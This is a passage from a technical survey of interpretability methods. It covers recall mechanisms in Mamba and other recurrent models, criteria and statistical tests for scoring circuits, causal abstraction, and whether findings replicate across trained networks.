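- Recovery at the query means that the first layer had already delivered what the model needs for the answer.
- Recovery at the key means that the first layer had not moved the key, leaving all the work to the second.

The table gives the likelihoods, in percent, for models of width 256. The Based model combines short convolutions with a more efficient form of attention. DeltaNet is a recurrent model that erases a key's old value before storing a new one.

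| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

On the normalized patching scale, restoring Mamba's state at the value scores less than 0.01, and restoring it at the query scores 1. Arora and colleagues called this mechanism direct retrieval because a single layer seemed to retrieve the answer from the list without first attaching keys to values. Consistent with this account, Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two, while the one-layer transformer failed.

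However, the layer that performs retrieval can vary. In a Mamba model of width 32, restoring the key brought the likelihood back to 70.9%, while restoring the query brought it back to only 3.4%, so retrieval happened in the second layer.

### Looking between the convolution and the state

Direct retrieval describes where the answer appears but not how the layer finds it. Arora and colleagues suspected that the convolution helps the layer find it, because Based also has a convolution and uses it to attach keys to values. They retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions. Models whose convolution covered at least two tokens learned the task, but those with a one-token convolution or no convolution failed almost completely. A one-token convolution covers only the current token, so it can't combine a key with a value.

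They then repeated the restoration experiment inside the layer, at the convolution's output. In nine of the ten trained models that performed well enough to analyse, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next* key recovered the answer. In "K 4 P 7 T 2", information about P therefore enters the state at T, where the convolution's input includes both P and 7. The remaining model, of width 32, moved the key to the value in its second layer.

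Mamba attaches keys to values before retrieving them. The convolution forms the pair, the state stores it, and the query reads it out, all within one layer. Pairing and retrieval are both finished before the second layer receives its input, so restoring the value there is too late to help.

The original measurements were correct, and the answer does reach the query within one layer. The mistake was to conclude that the layer had no intermediate step, because the experiment could not have detected one between its two measurement points. Any experiment that intervenes only at layer boundaries has this problem. It is safer to list the operations between those boundaries and test between them before naming a mechanism.

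Whether Mamba's method counts as "induction" depends partly on the definition. Arora and colleagues require only association followed by retrieval, which Mamba satisfies. A stricter definition that requires two layers, or storage at the value, would exclude it. Where the model forms the pair may not matter, though. A two-token convolution can't reach from one key back to the previous key, yet models with a convolution of that length learned the task, presumably by forming the pair at the value instead.

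### Does recall need the convolution?

Removing the convolution before training shows whether a network can learn the task without it, but not what a network trained with the convolution does. The result can also depend on how well the training suits the altered network. Okpekpe and Orvieto raised this objection in 2025, reporting that well-chosen learning rates recover much of Mamba's recall without the convolution.

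In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) tested the objection in small one-layer models with the state size fixed at 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs and the same training for every model, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 0.151 to 0.592 for Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, and from 0.518 to 0.983 for a model similar to DeltaNet. When Boesch and Wee tried three learning rates for the models without a convolution, the DeltaNet-like model improved to 0.870, but Mamba-2 never exceeded 0.172.

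The objection therefore holds for one family of models but, in this test, not for the other. The question remains open for Mamba because Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trains less well than the official one. The interventions inside Arora's trained models still show what those models do, whether or not another solution was available.

The task also affects which mechanism Mamba learns. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which related symbols need not be adjacent, just as "John" and "chicken" are separated in "John decided to have chicken". Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at width 256. Restoring the state between layers at the value's position now recovered most of the answer, so this version of Mamba had learned the same two-layer induction as a transformer.

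### Induction in a pretrained model

Wang and colleagues looked for induction in Mamba-130M, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it sequences with a random token A followed by B, then other tokens, then A again, after which the model should predict B. They used path patching, which changes an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen paths, keeping everything else at its original value. This separates a layer's own effect from the effects of later layers that respond to it.

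They worked backwards from the answer, using gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

1. They replaced each layer's state just before the second A with the state from a sequence containing a different B. At layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 reduces B's odds about 8,000-fold.
2. They replaced the convolution's output in layer 17 at one token at a time. Only the token after B mattered, with drops of 9.1 to 16.8.
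3. They replaced the inputs to that convolution. Altering B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2, and altering A lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4.

Arora and colleagues corrupted only the key, so they traced only the key's path. In the third step, Wang and colleagues altered A and B separately and found that both pass through the same convolution.

| | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the pair | An attention head copies A to B's position | Layer 17's convolution combines A and B at the token after B |
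| Storing it | In the residual stream at B | In layer 17's state |
| Retrieving B | A head in a later layer finds that position and copies B | The second A reads B from the state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm. Their evidence is strong for the route the information takes but weaker for the lookup itself. A direct test of the lookup would be to put two key-value pairs in the sequence, swap the stored keys but not the values, and check whether the model now gives the other pair's value. Layer 12 may also help over longer distances. At gaps of 64 and 128 tokens, patching it lowered the logit by about 2, more than patching layer 20 did, although they describe layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

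The one-token delay appears in Ensign's name task, in both of Wang's tasks and in most of Arora's small models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The architecture doesn't require it, though, because the convolution could combine A and B at B itself.

### Recalling facts

Unlike induction, which copies from the prompt, factual recall draws on knowledge in the weights. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied factual recall in Mamba-2.8b with prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". They swapped the subject for another, such as Pelé, and copied activations from the original run into the new one. On average over 400 facts, the activations that restored the original answer were at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. Transformers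 show the same pattern.

The components' roles were harder to separate. In transformers, the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of Mamba's layer had a strong effect only at the subject. Sharma and colleagues therefore restored the subject's activation while holding one component at its corrupted value. Blocking the layer's output did the most damage, which is unsurprising because the state's output and the gate both pass through it.

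The researchers also edited facts by making a small change to one weight matrix. Editing the output matrix worked best, but edits to any of the three main matrices succeeded across many early and middle layers. A successful edit shows that changing a matrix can override a fact, but not that the model stores the fact there, since dozens of matrices can hardly each be the only place it is stored.

In a transformer, an analyst can block what one token sends to one later token by cutting a single attention connection. This standard experiment does not carry over to Mamba, because the convolution and SiLU mix each token with its neighbours before the state stores them, so there is no separate contribution to cut. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's convolution input with an average, which blocks what it sends to every later token. Blocking the words that express the relation, such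 as "professionally played", reduced the correct answer's probability by up to 50% when done in the early and middle layers. Blocking the subject also reduced it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. The experiment shows at which layers information leaves a token, but not whether it goes straight to the end of the prompt or through words in between.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for general-purpose circuits in Mamba-130M rather than a circuit for one task. They compressed the model's activations into a smaller set of features and grouped those related to the tasks. Zeroing the strongest group gave a necessity score of 0.72, and copying its activations into another run gave a sufficiency score of 0.58. Circuits they found with linear probes scored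 0.55 for necessity and 0.42 for sufficiency.

Mohan and colleagues infer that Mamba's behaviour comes from several circuits working together. A sufficiency score of 0.58 fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the method missed some of the circuit's parts. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also have no stated formula, so 0.58 shouldn't be taken to mean that the circuit reproduces 58% of the behaviour.

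The study also identifies a bottleneck at layer 20 of Mamba-130M and at layer 40 of Mamba-370M. Mohan and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a layer that restricts the flow of information. When they removed layer 20, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.0%, while removing layer 19 or 21 cut it to about 33%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the word for a layer that the model needs in order to name the right person, which they found at layer 39. The study's layer 40 may be the same layer, because the study does not seem to number layers consistently across models. But since the two teams describe different properties, the layer 40 result does not necessarily confirm the earlier finding.

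They also report a measurement that is hard to reconcile with this: ablating layer 20 changed the model's output distribution hundreds of times more than ablating layer 19 or 21, but only ablating layer 19 or 21 reduced accuracy. The two tests may have removed different things. Mohan and colleagues also improved several state-space models by amplifying selected activations in the bottleneck layer, with an average gain of 8.27% across six benchmarks. This makes the layer a useful place to intervene, but it doesn't show what the layer computes.

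The units an analyst chooses can matter as much as the layer. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the "state sink", a tendency of state-space models to use unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens such as line breaks. In the original Mamba, the individual channels that a probe picks out carry the causal effect, but in Mamba-2 the cause has no unique location. This is possibly because Mamba-2 shares a single decay across a group of channels, while the original computes a step size for each channel.

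## Scoring a circuit and ruling out rival explanations

Most researchers give formulas for their circuit scores, though Mohan and colleagues do not. Even with a formula, a high score can mislead if the circuit leaves out a backup that the network also uses, or if a different explanation would have scored just as well. Researchers have studied these problems mainly in transformers and in small networks without recurrence, so their tests need some changes to suit recurrent models.

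### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for circuits when they studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences with names. Let $s(M)$ be the full model's score on a task and $s(C)$ its score when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. The notation $\setminus K$ means that the parts in the set $K$ are also ablated.

- Faithfulness: $|s(M) - s(C)|$ should be small.
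- Completeness: $|s(M \setminus K) - s(C \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of its other parts for which $|s(C \setminus K) - s(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

A complete circuit fails in the same way as the full model when the same parts are removed from both. Suppose a recurrent network must store one bit and output it later. Part $e$ writes the bit into two memory units, $p$ and $q$, and the network answers correctly if either copy survives. If neither does, its accuracy falls to chance, which is 50%.

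| Circuit | Alone | Without $p$ | Full model without $p$ | Faithfulness gap | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{e, p\}$ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| $\{e, p, q\}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The smaller circuit is perfectly faithful, but an analyst who relied on it would wrongly expect the network to fail without $p$. Removing the whole circuit would not expose the mistake, because without $e$, nothing writes the bit into $q$ either. The rest of the network therefore falls to 50%, and the circuit looks necessary.

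In the larger circuit, $q$ meets the minimality criterion because ablating it after $p$ has been removed lowers performance by 50 points. Single ablations would not reveal this drop and would count against the larger circuit, even though it is the complete one.

A circuit with 20 parts has over a million possible sets $K$, so researchers can check only a sample. It makes sense to include sets whose parts seem to do the same job.

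### How the metric and the ablation move the score

Suppose that, of two possible answers, the full model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives it 0.55. Both pick the right answer, so the circuit scores perfectly on accuracy. On logit difference, which here is the logarithm of the odds, the circuit recovers only 9% of the model's preference (0.20 out of 2.20). The KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's, is 0.29 (0 would mean they were identical).

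Averaging can also hide errors. If the model scores 4 and 2 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 4, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong by 2 on each prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring the gap on each prompt before averaging.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how much a circuit's measured performance can depend on the ablation method. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are transformers with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a sequence of random words, followed by the first few words again, and had to predict the word that had originally come next. Rarer and more common words were grouped separately, and each group had its own circuits. In Pythia-410m, the researchers started with the connections shared by all the word groups'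 circuits and added those found for only one group. This raised accuracy on that group by 45 percentage points when the ablated connections carried values from an altered prompt, by 36 points when they carried averages, and by 0.1 points when they carried zeros. With zeros, the model hardly worked at all, so the added connections had little to improve.

The score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The equivalent mistake in a recurrent network would be to keep a neuron intact at every time step when it mattered at only one of them.

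Shi and colleagues found that, for two circuits in GPT-2 small, substituting activations from an altered prompt did more damage when they replaced only the circuit's activations than when they replaced the whole model's. Zero ablation did not have this effect. A likely reason is that replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two prompts in one run. Patching a recurrent state at only some steps can create the same kind of mixture.

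### Comparing a circuit with chance

A circuit should at least beat random circuits of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random ones. However, the connections in the random circuits were drawn without regard to whether they joined up, so many of these circuits probably had few unbroken paths from input to output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from whole paths, which is a harder test.

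Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test measures whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them. They also varied the size of the random circuits. Two published circuits from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and two circuits from much smaller transformers were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. A large random circuit is likely to contain all of a small candidate, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the circuits from the smaller transformers are worse.

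They also devised three strict tests. An ideal circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores it. Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's. Removing any connection from the circuit should also matter more than removing one added at random.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary connections |
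|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (which name comes next) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (a later year in the same century) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Although the greater-than and indirect-object circuits are far from random, they are not close to ideal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

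Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a difference. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 80% of prompts, and the test allows a true rate from 40% to 60%. With ten prompts, eight losses would not reject the circuit, since a rate of 60% produces at least eight losses 17% of the time. With 100 prompts, 80 losses would easily reject it. A small test set therefore favours the circuit, so a report of a pass should include how large a difference the test could have detected.

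Trying many circuits creates the opposite risk. If 20 circuits are no better than chance and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. But in Shi's test for unnecessary connections, a significant result counts against the circuit, so the Bonferroni correction makes the test easier to pass.

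An automated search may consider thousands of circuits before it returns one, and a statistical correction that counts only the few circuits reported in the paper does not account for the others. The final score should therefore come from inputs that the search never used. The copying study had 1,500 sequences for each word group and split them into 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for validation and 225 for the final score. At 90% accuracy, 225 sequences give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, so a two-point gap between two such scores would be weak evidence of a real difference.

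### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Faithfulness concerns which parts matter, so a circuit can be faithful even if the analyst is wrong about what it computes. Causal abstraction tests the analyst's explanation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the framework in a 2025 paper, and it includes ordinary activation patching as one of its operations. The test has four steps.

1. State the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from the input or from earlier variables.
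2. Map each variable to a part of the network's state.
3. Run a base input and a source input. Copy the source's value of one variable into the base run, both in the algorithm and in the network.
4. Check whether the network's new output matches the algorithm's. The share of pairs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, used this to study a transformer that adds 1 to a binary number. Their algorithm has three variables for each digit: the original bit, a carry that is 1 if every lower bit is 1, and the output, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1. With 0101 as the base and 0011 as the source, the second digit from the left has bit 1 and carry 0 in the base, and bit 0 and carry 1 in the source, so both runs output 1 there. Copying only the source's carry into the base gives bit 1 and carry 1, so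 the algorithm predicts 0. Neither run gives that answer by itself, as in Wu and colleagues' test for a lookup.

Lu and colleagues report accuracies of 0.98 for the bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. Wrong algorithms scored at chance, 0.5. When they repeated the test during training, the accuracies jumped from about 0.5 to over 0.95 just as the network began to handle new numbers. This is good evidence that the network learned these variables, but the network was a transformer. The recurrent and state-space networks in the study never learned the task.

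Chance accuracy is 50% only if the pairs are balanced. With seven lower bits, the carry is 1 for only one number in 128. Two random numbers have the same carry 98.4% of the time, so a swap that did nothing would score 98.4%. The wrong algorithms' scores suggest that Lu's pairs did not have this problem. In general, an analyst should report accuracy separately for pairs where the algorithm predicts a change.

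In most networks, no single neuron corresponds to a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find suitable directions in the state. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + R R^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

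For example, if the swap uses the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base state (2, 1) has the value 2 along that direction and the source state (1, 3) has the value 3. The swap changes the base state's value from 2 to 3 and leaves its component perpendicular to the direction unchanged, which gives (2.6, 1.8).

Showing where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network takes more than agreement between the two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that it requires a constructive abstraction, which divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the remaining network variables.

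The algorithm with the highest score can also be the least informative. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several algorithms for how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. Of the algorithms that first combine two of the numbers, the one that combines the first two fitted best. But an algorithm whose intermediate variable covered all three numbers fitted perfectly at every layer. That perfect fit shows only that a large enough part of the state carries everything the answer depends on.

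Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing each activation with one from another input that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. For the binary task, activations said to hold the carry would come from a different number with the same carry, and activations said to be irrelevant could come from any number. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. A vague hypothesis passes easily, because if every detail of the input might matter, the only permitted replacement is the original activation. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many different replacements.

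### Several explanations for the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They also tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

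One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activity is 0 for the input (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1). The neuron computes OR if the analyst counts activity above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, with no clear further drop beyond four gates. These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. A completeness test would also reject circuits that leave out an active backup. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both fit perfectly.

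Méloux and colleagues discuss whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but finding out which algorithm it runs requires more criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit is a weak criterion because a single extra connection is hardly a reason to reject a different algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the map between state and variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. One assumption is that each input produces a different hidden state, which lets a flexible enough map identify both inputs in a swap. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer and produce a state that makes the network give it, so the analyst attributes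 to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they fitted nonlinear maps to Pythia models on a task similar to the indirect-object one. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models. An untrained network is therefore an essential control, because a score it can match is not evidence of a learned algorithm.

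One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410m, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Another reply is to test whether the map generalises. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low on test prompts with names that were not in its training data. New combinations of familiar names would have been a much weaker test.

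Restricting the map to linear functions is riskier for recurrent networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. But it cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences using nonlinear "onion" representations, which *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes. As a simplified example, such a network might store the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. No direction in the state holds the second digit alone, so a linear search would fail to find it even though the network stores it.

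Linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose one direction in the state is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and no part of the network uses it. Another direction sets the verb, which is "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −0.5), so both lead to "is". If the map uses the diagonal between the two directions, copying the woman's value along it changes the man's state to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although it has no effect when the network runs normally.

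In this example, copying each direction separately reveals the problem. The gender direction has no effect because the network doesn't use it, and the verb direction has no effect because both phrases have the same value there. In real cases, the directions may be harder to separate. Sutter and colleagues found such false variables in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The conditions for false variables can also arise in recurrent networks. In Langdon and Engel's network, for instance, a decoder could read irrelevant motion from a direction that hardly affected choices.

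### Circuits that vary with the data

The 75 copying circuits differed even when the task and the words' frequency stayed the same. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits found by three searches on fresh samples from the same word group shared only 21–27% of their connections. Circuits from different word groups overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same group, which could look like evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

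In functional tests, connections found for only one word group helped the other groups almost as much, so the tests did not support the idea that these connections are specific to one group. In Pythia-1.4b, the other groups received 97% of the benefit. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five word sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuits. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two different rules depending on a cue, and their method detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests were too insensitive, although they could have missed very small differences.

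The study made one decision per connection for all positions in the text, so it could not detect circuits that use the same connections at different times. This difference in timing is often what matters in a recurrent model.

*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes describing every circuit by what its components do and how they connect, so that researchers can compare circuits formally. A simpler step is to run the search several times and keep the components that most runs select.

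The method in *Certified Circuits* adds a guarantee to this kind of vote. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, excludes it if the search rejects it that often, and otherwise makes no decision.

Suppose someone changes $r$ examples in the original dataset. A run is unaffected if it happens to delete all $r$ of them, which has probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore shift a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. The decision is safe as long as this leaves a majority, which gives

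$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The guarantee covers five changed examples when $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, but none when $p = 0.5$, whatever the threshold. It therefore requires each search to discard most of the data. Rewording every prompt would change far more examples than the guarantee covers.

In image models, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2, they used up to 80% fewer connections with the same or better accuracy. These tests matter because a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would be stable and receive a perfect certificate.

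### When a probe and a swap disagree

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to convert a number $N$ to base $B$ and report the digit at position $D$. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The textbook method divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by $B$.

The output did not use the quotient $N/B^D$ from the token for $D$, although probes could read it from the state there, explaining 96% of its variance. The probe result seemed to fit the textbook method, but much of the information was also readable in untrained networks. Darade and Thorat tested what the output used by replacing what the output positions read at that token with values from another problem. Every answer stayed the same when the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, but 99.84% of answers changed to the other problem's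 answer when it differed only in $D$.

The route from that token to the output therefore carries the requested position rather than the quotient. The network could still have combined the numbers elsewhere, so the researchers searched for a sparse circuit. They found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ that joined only at the output. A circuit with about 20% of the candidate connections kept 93.4% accuracy. This is good evidence against the staged method the probes had suggested, but it does not show how the output positions calculate the answer.

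### Changes for recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, scoring units at particular times makes random circuits a much weaker control. If a memory must pass through 50 steps and a random circuit keeps each step's copy with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 copies only 0.5% of the time, so almost any sensible circuit will do better. A fairer control matches the circuit's number of units and how long each is active, but changes which units they are or when they act.

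Completeness tests also have to account for repair over time, so the analyst should include sets $K$ that contain the same unit at several steps.

Causal abstraction requires the algorithm to have a copy of each variable, such as the lamp's stored bit, at every step. Fitting a separate map for each of 40 steps would take 40 times as many parameters as fitting one. Fitting a single map on the first 20 steps and testing it on the next 20 is safer. Failure on the later steps would not necessarily refute the algorithm, because the network could represent the same variable differently there.

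A swap also gives a prediction for every later output. These predictions are not independent tests, because one wrong bit in the lamp network makes every later answer wrong until something corrects it, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole trials. If each of 100 trials is either right or wrong throughout and 90% are right, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Treating 100 steps from each trial as separate observations would wrongly give 0.3 points.

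## Repeating the finding in other trained networks

Resampling trials measures the uncertainty about one trained network. Training again from a different seed might produce a different circuit, and running more trials on the first network would not reveal that.

"Replication" can mean having another team analyse the same weights, training a new network from a different seed, or training a different architecture on the same task. The parts of the finding that should match are different for each kind of replication.

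| What changes | Weights | Geometry | Dynamics | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | Identical | Same | Same | Same |
| The seed | Will differ | May differ | Should match | Should match |
| The architecture | Not comparable | Will probably differ | May match in outline | Should match |

Geometry here means the shape that the hidden states form, including the distances and angles between them. Dynamics means where each state leads next.

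A claim has to be worded so that it could be true of a new network. Neuron 41 in one network has no special relation to neuron 41 in the next, so "Neuron 41 triggers the switch" has to be reworded, for example as "A few neurons stay silent until just before the switch, and silencing them prevents it."

Reanalysing the same weights is the kind of replication that takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do it first. Shi and colleagues tested published circuits in GPT-2 small this way. Reanalysis is also enough to settle some doubts about the work in earlier sections, such as which scaling factor lets the Sokoban network solve a 40 × 40 level.

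### Thousands of networks with similar fixed points

The best evidence for common solutions comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: three-bit memory, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations.

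They used a form of canonical correlation analysis, the method Li and colleagues used on the maze agent, to compare the geometry of the networks' activity. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. A trained network could be closer to an untrained network of its own type than to a trained network of another type, so the measure was partly detecting the networks' architecture rather than what they had learned.

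To compare dynamics on the memory task, they turned each network into a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. For the one-unit memory, this graph would have three nodes. The two stable points would lead only to themselves, and the unstable point would lead to each stable point about half the time. The graphs of the trained networks were very similar across architectures, although the geometry differed.

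However, the team discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were under 10% of the population, but the graphs were meant to detect differences like this. Some of the discarded networks may have had the usual structure, with the search missing some of their fixed points. The agreement is still impressive, but it was shown only for the networks that remained.

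### Tasks that leave more room

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found much more variety. Their simplest network had two neurons and four weights. It started in the state (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. Among 10,000 trained networks, some settled at a stable point near the target, some circled through it repeatedly, and others passed through it once and then decayed. All of these are correct because the task specifies the network's state only at that one later moment.

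They also trained 400 plain networks on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network received two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", and had to produce a third after the same gap. Training used gaps of 20 to 50 steps. At "Ready", one network started counting down from the longest gap, and the "Set" pulse moved it back to an earlier point on the same path. If "Set" came too late, the network responded before receiving it. Another network used separate paths for the two waits, and its first path was a closed loop. The two networks behaved alike on the gaps used in training and differently only on longer ones.

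Fixed points are little help with tasks like this, which depend on activity that is still changing. Turner and colleagues therefore merged parts of the state space that had the same output and the same past and future responses to inputs, and drew the result as a graph. The 400 networks for each task produced only a few different graphs, each representing a different solution.

Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2019 study to the choice of tasks and to their use of unfamiliar inputs. This seems right, because a three-bit memory has to hold any of eight values until the next pulse, which leaves the network less freedom than reaching a target once. The studies also differed in focus, with the 2019 comparison concentrating on fixed points and the later one on whole sequences of responses.

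A mechanism can also repeat in part, and a single verdict of "replicated" or "not replicated" would leave out which parts repeated. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes 20 networks that switched the frequency of their average activity between four bands, from theta (4–7 Hz) to gamma (30–50 Hz). They switched by changing which neurons were most active, by shifting the neurons' average activity, or by changing the neurons' relative timing so that some oscillations cancelled in the average. The mix of these methods used for each pair of rhythms varied between training runs, but in every run the neurons producing theta formed a separate population.

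### Why similar activity can hide different dynamics

A one-neuron network that keeps a running total, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, has the states 1, 1, 1 when it receives the inputs 1, 0, 0. A one-neuron network that loses half its activity at every step, $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, has the same states when it receives 1, 0.5, 0.5, so comparing their activity shows no difference. But if we add 0.1 once to each network's state, the first network keeps the whole disturbance indefinitely, while the disturbance in the second shrinks to 0.0125 after three steps.

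Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules by which states change. It has four steps.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector. A linear rule can often describe nonlinear dynamics much better with this history.
3. Compress the vectors to a chosen number of directions, and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next compressed vector from the current one.
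4. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix until it is as close as possible to the other's, and measure the difference that remains:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose one network keeps 90% of its activity along its first direction and 50% along its second, and another does the reverse. Swapping the directions makes the matrices identical, so the distance is 0. If the second network instead had factors of 0.9 and −0.5, no rotation or reflection could remove the difference, and the distance would be 1.

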